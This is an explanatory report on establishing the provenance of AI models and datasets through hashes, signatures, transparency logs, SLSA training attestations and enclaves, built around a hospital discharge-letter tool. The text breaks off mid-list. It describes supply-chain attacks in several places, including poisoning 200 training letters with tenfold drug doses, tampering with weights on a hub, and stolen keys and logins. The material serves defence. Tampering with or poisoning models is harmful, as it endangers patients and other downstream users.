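# Establishing where AI models and training data come from, and agreeing across organisations on how to do it

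## What does provenance mean for AI models and data?

Provenance is the evidence of where something came from and what has happened to it since. Art dealers use the word for the record of a painting's owners, and software engineers use it for the record of the source code, tools and steps that produced a program. In artificial intelligence (AI), it mainly concerns models, which are large files of numbers produced by training, and the datasets used to train them. The record should establish who made a model or dataset, what inputs and process they used, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

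Most organisations build their AI systems partly from other organisations' models, data, software, hardware and services, which often depend on components from somebody else. These components and the organisations behind them form the AI supply chain, and a fault or an attack anywhere in it can reach everyone further down. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google protects its own models and lists what an organisation should be able to answer about any model it runs: who created it and on what system, whether anyone has changed it since publication, which data went in, how that data was processed beforehand, and which evaluations the model has been through.

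### One product and its suppliers

Suppose a small firm that sells software to hospitals wants a tool that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. It cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone may copy and run. A laboratory in another country trained this base model and uploaded it to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models from many producers. The firm then buys 60,000 anonymised discharge letters from a data vendor and fine-tunes the model on them, which means training it a little further to suit the task. Three hospitals install the fine-tuned model.

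NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries, divides the chain into five parts. In the hospital case they look like this:

| Part of the chain | In the hospital case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text behind the base model; the 60,000 letters | The laboratory; the data vendor |
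| Models | The base model; the fine-tuned model | The laboratory, then the hub that stores it; the firm |
| Software | The training library and the smaller packages it needs; the hospital application | Outside maintainers, many of them volunteers; the firm |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Rented processors, their drivers and firmware, file storage | The cloud company and the chip maker |
| Outside services | A hosted service that turns doctors' dictation into notes | The company that runs the service |

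The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into four parts instead of five (data, model, application and infrastructure), but the difference matters little. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) also points out that different teams usually handle each stage of a model's life, and that between stages the model sits in storage, where anyone with permission to write files could alter it. With so many parties involved, it is hard to assign responsibility. If a discharge letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, the cause might be in the web pages that the laboratory collected, the vendor's letters, a bug in the training library or the firm's own code, and the letter alone would not show which.

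### Hashes, signatures and logs

Most technical evidence of provenance starts from a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The hash is 64 characters long even for a weights file of many gigabytes, so a firm can check a large download by comparing its short hash with the published one. But the firm needs to get the published hash from a trustworthy source, because an intruder who replaces the file on a model hub can often replace the hash beside it too.

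A digital signature deals with this problem. The laboratory keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key, and the signature fits only the exact content that the laboratory signed. The intruder can still replace the weights, then, but cannot produce a valid signature to go with them. (The firm must also know that the public key really is the laboratory's, which is much of the work in practical model signing.)

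Models seldom come as a single file. A release might consist of weights in several pieces, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. A manifest lists all of these files with a hash for each. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) describes a signing format in which one signature covers the whole manifest. If someone changes only the configuration file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest and the check fails.

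An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, which is any file or set of files that passes along the chain. The data vendor might attest that the dataset with a given hash holds 60,000 letters from four hospitals and that its staff removed all patients' names in March. The signature shows that the vendor made this statement about this exact dataset, but does not prove that all the names were removed.

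None of this helps if a thief obtains the laboratory's private key, because the thief's signatures pass every check. A transparency log can reveal the theft. It is a public record that people can add entries to, but nobody can alter or remove an entry without being detected. If users accept only releases in the log, the thief has to add the forged release to it, where the laboratory can see it. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) presents logs as a way for users to detect problems and respond to them.

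Someone still has to check the log. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of an imaginary phone maker that logs a manifest for every software update. A thief with the company's key could publish a malicious update and log a fake manifest for it, and the log alone would not prevent this. The company's security staff therefore compare each entry with their own list of releases and replace the key if they find an entry they do not recognise. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, such checkers must download and inspect every entry at least once, even if only some concern them.

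A signature is also only as secure as the cryptography behind it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so the public can't yet tell whether today's model signatures use them, but the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October, sets out how the US standards institute NIST wants digital signatures to move to post-quantum algorithms. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes trial implementations of two of these algorithms, built during work on Sigstore, a free signing service.

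### Claims, and whom to believe

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signature can support, each attributed to whoever makes it. In an integrity claim, identity A attests that model X has a certain hash, which identifies its exact files. A provenance claim adds the model's history, with A attesting that process P produced X from inputs I. A property claim can cover anything else about the model, such as its score of 87 per cent on a set of medical exam questions. Integrity and provenance claims are familiar from ordinary software. CoSAI adds property claims because a model's behaviour is much harder to work out from its files.

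CoSAI recommends that producers and users handle all of these through what it calls the claimant model. The producer signs a claim, which ties it to the producer's identity. The user decides whether to trust that identity before checking the signature. If the claim proves false, the producer cannot disown it, and the user can stop trusting that producer. No central authority decides which claims are true. For example, the hospital firm might accept the laboratory's claim about its own training run but reject the same claim from an anonymous account on the hub.

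Even "the producer" may not be specific enough. Chaudhuri and colleagues separate the trainer, whose training job produced the weights, from the publisher, whose account uploaded them. The trainer may have reason to distrust the publisher or the storage in between. The publisher's signature alone is not evidence that the weights stayed intact between training and upload.

The claimant model comes from Google's work on transparency logs, and the original requires more than CoSAI's summary does. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's log software, requires claims to be falsifiable. Besides a claimant and a "believer" who acts on the claim, it includes a verifier who can find out whether the claim is true and an arbiter who acts when it is false. CoSAI moves fairly quickly from a valid signature to belief and leaves the discovery of false claims mostly to chance,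 apart from suggesting that hubs could check claims independently. This gap matters because the three kinds of claim differ greatly in who could detect a false one.

The firm can recompute the hashes of the base model in minutes, but only the laboratory can confirm whether it meant to release those files, as with the phone maker and its updates. If the exam questions and test settings are public, the firm can also check the 87 per cent by running the test again. The repeated score could be accurate but still misleading if the questions were in the training data. The claim about how the laboratory trained the model is the hardest to check, because nobody at the firm saw the training and the weights contain no readable record of it.

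How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Trillian's documentation describes how a believer can either act on a claim at once and let verifiers catch false claims later, or wait until someone has verified it. The firm could reasonably trust the laboratory's test score for an experiment on old notes, but it should run the test itself before the tool writes letters about living patients.

### What ordinary software has that models lack

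Outsiders can sometimes check claims about how ordinary software was built. The makers of the USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, keep a log whose entries each identify a version of the source code, the tools that built it and the hash of the finished program. According to transparency.dev, anyone can fetch that code, run those tools and check whether they get the same hash. They can also read the source code to learn what the program does, but neither check works well for a large model.

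Unlike source code, a model's weights are millions or billions of numbers, and what the model has learned is spread across them, so no reviewer can read the file and establish what the model will do. Engineers can take an ordinary program apart even without its source, but Chaudhuri and colleagues write that testing a model on a small fraction of all possible inputs gives only a partial picture of its behaviour. Inspection is unlikely to reveal that someone has altered a few weights. The file's history therefore has to supply more of the evidence than it does for a program.

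Much of that history is about data. The code that defines a model may be short and public, but the training data determines how the model answers a question about a drug. Chaudhuri and colleagues call datasets a new class of dependency that engineers track far less well than code. People clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving it a new version number, and it is usually too big for anyone to review after each change. The proportions of the data also matter. CoSAI gives the example of a training mix with 80 per cent of its text from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. The same files in other proportions would produce a different model, so a record that only names the files is incomplete.

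Machine-learning engineers already record some of this history as lineage, the chain of earlier datasets and models from which a given one descends. The hospital tool's lineage runs back through the fine-tuned model to the base model and the vendor's letters, and from the base model to whatever the laboratory used. Chaudhuri and colleagues use "provenance" for a broader record that also covers the machines and software involved and includes signatures on the inputs and outputs.

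Users can seldom check a model's provenance by repeating its training. The eight-country guidance recommends "reproducible builds" for models as well as for software, in which the developer releases the components with instructions, and the user assembles the model and compares checksums. This advice suits the firm's training library far better than its base model. Training a large model costs too much for most users to repeat. It often involves improvised steps across several systems, with no central record of them, and engineers can add new data or code mid-run. Even with identical inputs, processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow until the final files no longer match bit for bit. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence against the laboratory. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that useful provenance must be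 recorded during the build, on a protected system that signs the record, rather than from memory afterwards.

### Authentic does not mean safe

A model is authentic if it is, byte for byte, what the named producer released. An authentic model can still be dangerous. Suppose an employee of the data vendor alters 200 of the 60,000 letters so that a certain drug always appears with ten times the proper dose. The vendor signs the dataset without knowing about the change. The firm verifies the signature, fine-tunes its model, and signs the result. The hospitals verify the firm's signature. Every check correctly passes, but the tool may have learned to write the wrong dose.

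The eight-country guidance makes the same point about hashes and signatures on data. They can show whether data has changed since the source published it, but not whether someone altered it before then. Buying from reputable suppliers lowers the risk but "does not eliminate all risk". CoSAI also accepts that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. However, it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if failures occur. Signing a faulty model seems more likely to expose the producer to such claims, because the signature ties the producer to the exact files that failed.

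Once a pharmacist notices the wrong dose, however, a good record lets the firm find and withdraw every model it trained on those letters. The firm can also use the vendor's signature to determine whether the altered letters were already in the dataset when the vendor sold it.

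## How can a user check that model files come from the named producer?

The hospital firm can use a saved hash to check that its copy of the base model hasn't changed, but *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the files were the right ones to begin with. To check that, the firm needs the laboratory's signature. Since June 2025 producers have had a common format for signing models, the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any size and file type. A free program called model-signing creates and checks the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the program's first stable version in April 2025.

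### From files to a signature

The producer runs one command on the folder that holds the model, and the program carries out five steps.

1. It hashes every file. If file i has content fᵢ, its hash is hᵢ = H(fᵢ), where H is usually SHA-256. The program can also hash a very large file in pieces, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes the manifest in a fixed order, so that the same files always give the same result. With p for a file's path, M = [(p₁, h₁), …, (pₙ, hₙ)].
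3. It joins the hashes end to end and hashes the result: R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ). This root hash identifies the whole model in one short string, which other documents can cite.
4. It writes R and M into a statement S, in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about a supply chain. It then signs the statement with the producer's private key sk, giving σ = Sign(sk, PAE(S)). The encoding PAE puts the document's type and length in front of its content, so that nobody can pass the signed bytes off as another kind of document.
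5. It saves S, σ and whatever a user needs for checking them, such as a certificate, in one small file called a bundle. The bundle sits beside the model, and the model's own files stay as they were.

The user's program first checks σ against S and the producer's public key. It then hashes the user's files and compares each hash with the one in M. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) tested this on Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The signed model passed the check, then failed it after the tester deleted the model's configuration file.

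An extra file also makes the check fail, unless the user chooses to ignore files that are not in the manifest. Sigstore's *Releases* lists this option as new in version 1.1.0. It helps users who keep notes in the model's folder, but an intruder could add a script that the loading software runs, and the check would still pass. The producer can also exclude files, such as a README, which the signature then does not protect.

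A producer could sign each file separately instead, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix files from different releases. A tokenizer from one version and weights from another would both have valid signatures but might produce nonsense together. Red Hat also objects to signing a model as one large block, because a small change then means signing everything again. The manifest helps less with this than Red Hat suggests, because any change still requires a new signature, though the producer only needs to rehash the changed file.

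### An example with three files

Real weights are too long to print, so suppose the laboratory's three files each contain one word: "abc" in the configuration, "hello" in the weights and "test" in the tokenizer. The table gives the first eight characters of each file's SHA-256 hash. In the second case, an intruder changes one byte of the weights, turning "hello" into "Hello". In the third, the hospital firm fine-tunes the model, and the weights become "world".

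| | As released | One byte changed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | ba7816bf |
| model.safetensors | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | 486ea462 |
| tokenizer.json | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 |
| Root hash | R | R′ | R″ |
| Check against the laboratory's signature | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Check against a new signature by the firm | Not applicable | Not applicable | Passes |

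The intruder could try to hide the change by writing 185f8db3 into the manifest. The hashes would then match, but S would no longer be the statement that the laboratory signed, so the check on σ would fail. The intruder could also sign the edited statement with another key, which would produce a valid signature under the wrong name. The firm therefore has to specify whose signature it expects. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, signing works with default settings, but verification has none because no default would be sensible.

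The laboratory's signature also fails on the fine-tuned model, as it should, because the laboratory never released those weights. The firm signs a new manifest in its own name and keeps the laboratory's bundle with the original base model. CoSAI calls for a new signature after any such change, including quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. If a volunteer uploads a quantised copy of a model, users cannot check that copy with the original producer's signature. The firm's signature also does not prove that its model is derived from the laboratory's. Proving that would require an attestation of how the firm trained it.

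### Keys, certificates and logins

The firm still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the laboratory. OMS allows several ways to establish this, which differ mostly in what happens after someone steals the matching private key.

With a bare key pair, the laboratory might use the same private key for years. The firm has to get the public key by a route that an intruder doesn't control, perhaps with the contract. If a thief copies the private key, any forgery signed with it will pass the check until users learn to reject that key.

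A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. With certificates, the firm only needs to trust the authority instead of collecting a key from every producer. A self-signed certificate, in which the producer vouches for itself, adds little to a public key alone. Someone who steals the private key can keep signing files as the producer until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it. The program also works with hardware devices that store the private key and make it hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to request signatures.

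In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the intruders inserted their code into SolarWinds' product before the company signed it with its own key, so a different kind of key would not have stopped them. The attack is therefore a poor example of the danger of leaked signing keys, though CoSAI cites it as one.

Sigstore lets producers sign models without long-lived keys. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, an engineer or the training job logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then ties a new public key to that login with a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Once the model is signed, a public transparency log records the signature and the certificate. A user can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the producer signed while the certificate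 was valid.

This makes a stolen key almost useless, because its certificate expires so soon. The risk shifts to the engineer's login, since a thief who takes over the account can get a new certificate and sign anything. Like the phone maker, the company still has to watch the log for entries under its own identity, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong.

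| Attacker | Bare key | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters files on the hub or on the way to the user | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Signs a fake model under another name | Fails if the user has the right public key | Fails if the user checks the name on the certificate | Fails if the user checks both the identity and the login provider |
| Steals the private key | Succeeds until users reject the key | Succeeds until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | Has only until the short-lived certificate expires |
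| Takes over the producer's login | Gains nothing unless the account also gives access to the key | Same as for a bare key | Succeeds, but leaves an entry in the log |
| Controls the certificate authority | Gains nothing | Can issue a certificate in the producer's name | Can do the same, and the log may reveal it |

### What a compromised hub can do

CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. The reasoning is sound but limited. The hub stores the weights, the bundle and perhaps the public key, but the producer's private key (or login) never passes through it, so the hub cannot forge the producer's signature on altered weights.

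The hub could still delete the bundle and offer the altered model unsigned, which would fool any user who treats signatures as optional. It could also serve an old release with a known fault, because the producer's signature on that release is still valid. To prevent this, the user has to know which version to expect.

The user's source for the public key matters as well. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to check models on NGC, NVIDIA's own hub. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, so an intruder with full control of the hub could replace all three. A user who saved the certificate earlier, or got it through a separate channel, would notice the substitution.

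Some hubs might sign on the producer's behalf, which weakens the protection further. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), by Google's security team and Kaggle, a model hub that Google owns, describes a prototype in which the hub automatically signs the models that authors upload. The signature names the author's Kaggle account, and Kaggle itself confirms the login. Authors need not learn anything new, but an intruder who controlled such a hub could sign as any of its users, and the victims would have to find the false entries in the log.

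Users of software registries also need to check who produced a file, but a registry's signature shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). The signature protects users from an altered copy on another server, but if a thief uploads a release with a stolen access token, the registry signs it as it would a genuine one.

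### When to sign and when to verify

CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training produces the weights, because a signature made only at publication would not reveal tampering in between. A second signature at publication is still useful because it shows that the laboratory meant to release the model. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, after it has optimised and packaged the model, so its signature does not protect against tampering during those stages.

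Early signing depends on people remembering to do it. Google (2025) wants training software to sign models automatically, without developers having to change their code. Even then, the signature only protects the model after it is signed, so an intruder already inside the training system can alter the weights before the system signs them.

Users should check more than once. OpenSSF lists three occasions: when a model arrives at a hub, when somebody selects it for an application, and when somebody uses it as the basis for another model. CoSAI adds a check immediately before the software loads the weights into memory. The firm might verify its download on Monday and load the model on Friday, and anyone with access to its storage could swap the files in between. A server that can read and hash 2 gigabytes a second would need just over a minute to check a 131-gigabyte model from NVIDIA's catalogue.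 The firm could do this whenever a server starts, but it would take too long to repeat for every discharge letter.

In CoSAI's process, once the user has verified the signer's identity and the files, they apply any further rules the organisation sets. For example, a company might refuse models in the pickle format because a pickle file can run code as it loads, no matter who signed it.

In a large company, several teams may add their own signatures to a model. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by model-signing project contributor ralphbean, describes an example. The security team checks the producer's signature and adds its own, the quality team adds signed test results, and the production server refuses to load the model unless both teams have approved it. Ralphbean's companion proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, argues that the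 producer's signature should cover only the model and not these later statements, because each new test result would otherwise break it. However, somebody could then remove a bad test result without invalidating the model's signature, so the server needs a rule that requires the test result to be there.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. Since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes on NGC, which it describes as the first major hub to offer signed models. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge, which users could mistake for the original developer's signature. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, carries the badge, but users check its signature with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore proves that NVIDIA published this copy, and users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are Meta's.

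IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, using the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. It gives users the exact command for checking the models. But it calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it, so a hospital that automates the check should watch for such changes.

Hugging Face has moved more slowly on signing. When ralphbean wrote the proposal on naming, the hub had no feature for signing the models it receives, and the OMS project planned to approach it about one. Producers can still sign a model themselves and upload the bundle with it. In June 2026 the hub began letting automated build systems upload models without a stored password-like token (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but it protects the upload and does not sign the model. It could be a step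 towards signing, since Nesbitt notes that a registry that receives a verified identity with each upload can easily produce signed evidence of where the upload came from.

It is harder to say how many people check the signatures. NVIDIA reports which models it signs but not how many downloads users verify, and the Kaggle case study says signing "dramatically improves trust" but gives no measurement. A signature protects users only if someone checks it, so the share of downloads that users verify would measure progress better than the number of signed models.

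CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models:

- At level 1, basic artefact integrity, the producer signs the files as they are, with no account of how it made them.
- At level 2, signature chaining and lineage, signatures also link a model to the models and datasets from which the producer derived it.
- At level 3, structured attestations and policy integration, signed records describe the model's development and properties, and software accepts or rejects the model automatically on the basis of those records.

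The OMS signatures that NVIDIA and IBM publish seem to belong at level 1. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to deal with one another for some time, which limits what the more advanced ones can do. If the hospital firm reached level 3 but its data vendor signed nothing, the firm's record would have a gap at the vendor, and the firm would have to decide whether to accept the letters anyway.

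### Wrong names, stolen logins and faulty tools

Most users will probably see a badge or a line of text showing that a signature is valid, and some will check nothing else. But an attacker can sign a malicious model with an ordinary Google account and get a valid signature within minutes. The user therefore needs to know which identity the laboratory signs with, such as releases@lab.example, and which login provider it uses. The same address at another provider may belong to somebody else or have been checked less carefully.

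A stolen login is harder to deal with, because the signature then carries the correct name. Short-lived certificates should limit the damage to the time the thief can log in, but only if Sigstore works properly. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, reports a flaw involving the signature algorithm Ed25519 that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access. Chainguard found the flaw and published instructions for fixing it.

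The checking program can also be wrong. Because of a bug, the command-line version of model-signing 1.0 could report success when verification had failed. It also returned the success code to other software, so an automatic system relying on that code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A firm can guard against such faults by occasionally altering a file in a test copy and confirming that its system rejects the model. NVIDIA recommends checking the hash of the model-signing program when installing it, since an attacker could supply a false copy of the program too.

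Producers also have to replace keys, either on a schedule or after a theft. Users then need the new public key from a trustworthy source, and they still need the old one to check models signed earlier. After a theft, they also have to tell the producer's signatures from the thief's. They can use the date of each signature if a log entry reliably records it, but without that date they may have to reject every signature made with the stolen key.

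Producers who use Sigstore have no long-lived key to replace, but users must keep up with changes to Sigstore's own keys. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a version of the program that Red Hat maintains, describes doing this with The Update Framework, a system for distributing new keys safely. The user of a private Sigstore service installs a starting file once, which must be genuine because the program relies on it when fetching later keys automatically.

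### Signatures that must last for years

A hospital might use a model for five years, or an archive might keep it for fifty. If someone learns during that time to forge signatures under the algorithm the producer used, users can no longer tell a forged signature from a genuine one, even if the producer kept its key secret.

The announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 made this concern more urgent. The weaknesses they found have always existed in the underlying mathematics and are not programming errors that an update could fix. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum algorithms, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the two companies, Google, Microsoft and four others had backed the US government's call for everyone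 to move as soon as possible.

None of this shows that anyone can forge a model signature. The model-signing program uses elliptic-curve algorithms when a producer signs with a private key. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, by hsiangjenli, reproduces the code, which uses one called ECDSA. But outsiders cannot tell whether ECDSA is among the unnamed algorithms. Producers have reason to replace it anyway, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the replacement of elliptic-curve and RSA algorithms a "historic transition".

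The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was still only a candidate for standardisation, and no system in use was affected. Green thinks AI has become good at finding such weaknesses at a fortunate time, while cryptographers are still choosing the replacements. A producer would be sensible to make the algorithm easy to change and not to count on any one lasting for decades.

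OMS makes this fairly easy because the signature is in a separate file. Once the tools support a post-quantum algorithm, the laboratory can add a second bundle without changing the model. It should do so while the old signature is still trustworthy, and check that the files it signs are the ones it originally released. A log entry from before the old algorithm failed would also help show that a signature is genuine, provided the log's own signatures are still trustworthy. If the laboratory closes before it can add the second bundle, a hub or an archive could check the old signature before the old algorithm fails and sign a dated record of the result, but users would have to trust whichever organisation signed the record.

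## How can a producer show how a model was trained?

The hospitals can check the firm's signature to find out whose model they have installed. They may also want evidence that the firm started from the laboratory's base model and trained it only on the vendor's 60,000 letters. Software engineers meet a similar need with a signed record of the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. In 2023 Google proposed that model producers sign a similar record of training. Training also turns inputs into an output, so Google treated it as a "build" and the training data as a "dependency", the engineers' word for an outside component that a program needs.

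### The record of a build

OMS signatures already use the in-toto statement format, which can hold many kinds of claim. Each statement names its subject (the artefact the claim concerns), the type of claim and the claim itself. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject by its hash alone, so the statement still applies after someone renames the model, and nobody can attach it to different weights.

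For builds, the claim usually follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording software builds and protecting them from tampering. The table lists SLSA's main fields and their closest equivalents in training.

| Field | In a software build | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished program | Root hash of the trained model |
| Builder | The service that ran the build | The training platform |
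| Build type | The kind of process, with a link to its description | For example, a standard fine-tuning procedure |
| External parameters | What the customer asked for, such as a certain version of the code | Number of passes over the data, learning rate, random seed |
| Internal parameters | Settings that the service chose | Type and number of processors |
| Resolved dependencies | Source code and packages, with hashes | Base model, datasets, training script, software libraries |
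| Metadata | Run number, start and finish times | The same |
| By-products | Build logs | Training logs |

Written out in words, an attestation for the firm's fine-tuning might look like this:

> The model with root hash R″ came from run 4471 on the training service train.cloud.example, which followed its standard procedure for fine-tuning a language model. The customer asked for one pass over the data in batches of 20 letters, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and random seed 17. The service used two H100 processors. It fetched the base model with root hash R, the dataset of 60,000 letters with hash D, the customer's training script with hash T, and a software image with hash C. The run started at 09:12 on 3 November 2026 and finished at 10:05. The training log has hash L. Signed: train.cloud.example.

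A hospital's software would first check the signature and whether this signer may vouch for this builder. GitHub, for example, can sign records for its own build service but not for Google's. The software would then compare the firm's settings with what the hospital expects and reject any it does not recognise, because SLSA treats whatever a build service's customer supplies as untrusted. The hospital need not check details about the processors, since they come from the service, which it has already decided to trust. That trust extends to all the software, hardware and people that could affect the run or the record, because the builder's name stands for all of them.

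The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness, even at its highest build level. If the training script downloaded extra letters during the run, the record might not mention them, and the hospitals wanted to rule out extra data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also proposes that producers record the rules for sampling the data, since a list of files doesn't show the proportions in which they were used.

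### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA's *Build* track has four levels, from 0 to 3, and level 0 requires nothing. At level 1, the build platform automatically generates a record, which may be incomplete or unsigned. This helps engineers catch their own mistakes, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record itself, which guards against tampering after the build. A level 3 service also prevents runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the customer's code, so the customer's training script could forge the record only by exploiting a serious flaw in the service.

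Google saw no need for a special version of SLSA for machine learning, though it wanted better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. Hardware was a larger obstacle, because the existing build services that Google recommended, such as GitHub Actions, suited only models that could be trained without specialised processors, which excludes most language models. Two years later, in June 2025, OpenSSF was still planning to add training-data sources and hardware details to its model signatures.

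### A signed account can be false

Suppose an engineer at the firm adds 200 letters, copied from a former client without permission, to the training data and leaves them out of the record. If the firm writes and signs its own record, the signature will still be valid. As with the vendor's claim about patients' names, the signature does not prove that the statement is true. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal for recording the work of AI coding agents, that a signature does not show that the record is complete either.

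A level 2 or 3 service makes this kind of lie harder only if the producer does not control the service. A laboratory that trains in its own data centre is both producer and builder, so it may still be able to sign any claim it likes about its runs, even if it isolates them well.

### Letting an outsider run the training

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and records the software environment. It then signs an in-toto record and an AI bill of materials, a structured inventory of what went into the model. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, so they cannot easily skip or alter the record.

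In tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. That is 3 per cent of the shortest training time and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest. The tests used small models. Hashing a language model and its data would take longer, but so would training the model.

The restrictions rule out most real work for now. The platform handles only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow, so the firm could not fine-tune its language model there. The hospitals would also have to trust the platform's operator, which signs everything with a single key. They would have to trust the container software too, since a developer who escaped from the container could falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform,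 but they describe theirs as a proof of concept unfit for production. The platform also does not check data for poisoning, so it would accept the vendor's 200 altered letters and still produce an accurate record of the training.

### Refusing models that lack evidence

Training records protect an organisation only if it rejects models that lack them. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that an organisation places in front of its training and production systems. The gate checks signatures and training claims, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and logs the reasons.

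In one worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model until someone repackages it safely or supplies the missing evidence. If the organisation also loads the model in a sealed test environment and sees it try to contact outside computers, the gate blocks it.

The organisation still has to trust whoever signed the claims, because the gate can check that a claim is present and intact but not that it is true. The proposal has no test results yet, but Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks the gate stops, how much delay it adds and how often it holds up harmless models. If it holds up too many, organisations may switch it off. Even the signatures that NVIDIA and IBM publish include no information about training, so a strict gate would probably quarantine most of the models an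 organisation might want.

### Linking the records together

The hospitals need the histories of the base model and the letters as well as the firm's own record. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) gives each dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights its own signed statement, linked to the statements for whatever it came from. If researchers find a security flaw in a training library, the firm can follow the links to every model it trained with that library.

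Users must trust the dataset providers, the signing authorities and the systems that hold the signing keys. Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoned data among TAIBOM's uses, but its hashes would not reveal the vendor's altered letters because the dataset already contained them when it was signed. The researchers have published a toolkit but no measurements of its performance.

They leave two practical problems open. First, once the pharmacist discovers the wrong dose, somebody has to withdraw the statement about the letters and every later statement that relies on it. The second problem is the amount of computing needed to sign petabytes of data, which they suggest reducing by hashing only a sample of the blocks. Suppose the vendor divides its letters into 600 blocks and signs the hashes of 60. An intruder who alters two blocks at random has an 81 per cent chance of touching none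 of the 60, and one who knows which blocks the signature covers can avoid them altogether. The saving hardly seems worth this risk, since a hundred machines, each hashing 2 gigabytes a second, could hash a whole petabyte in under an hour and a half.

### Training inside an enclave

Hardware can do part of the observer's job. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains how an enclave can also prove to a remote user which program it is running, using a hash to identify the program.

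Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system for language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both of which support enclaves. It works in four steps:

1. The Intel processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes its contents.
2. The program inside asks the NVIDIA processor for signed evidence of its own configuration.
3. The program trains the model and hashes the inputs and outputs.
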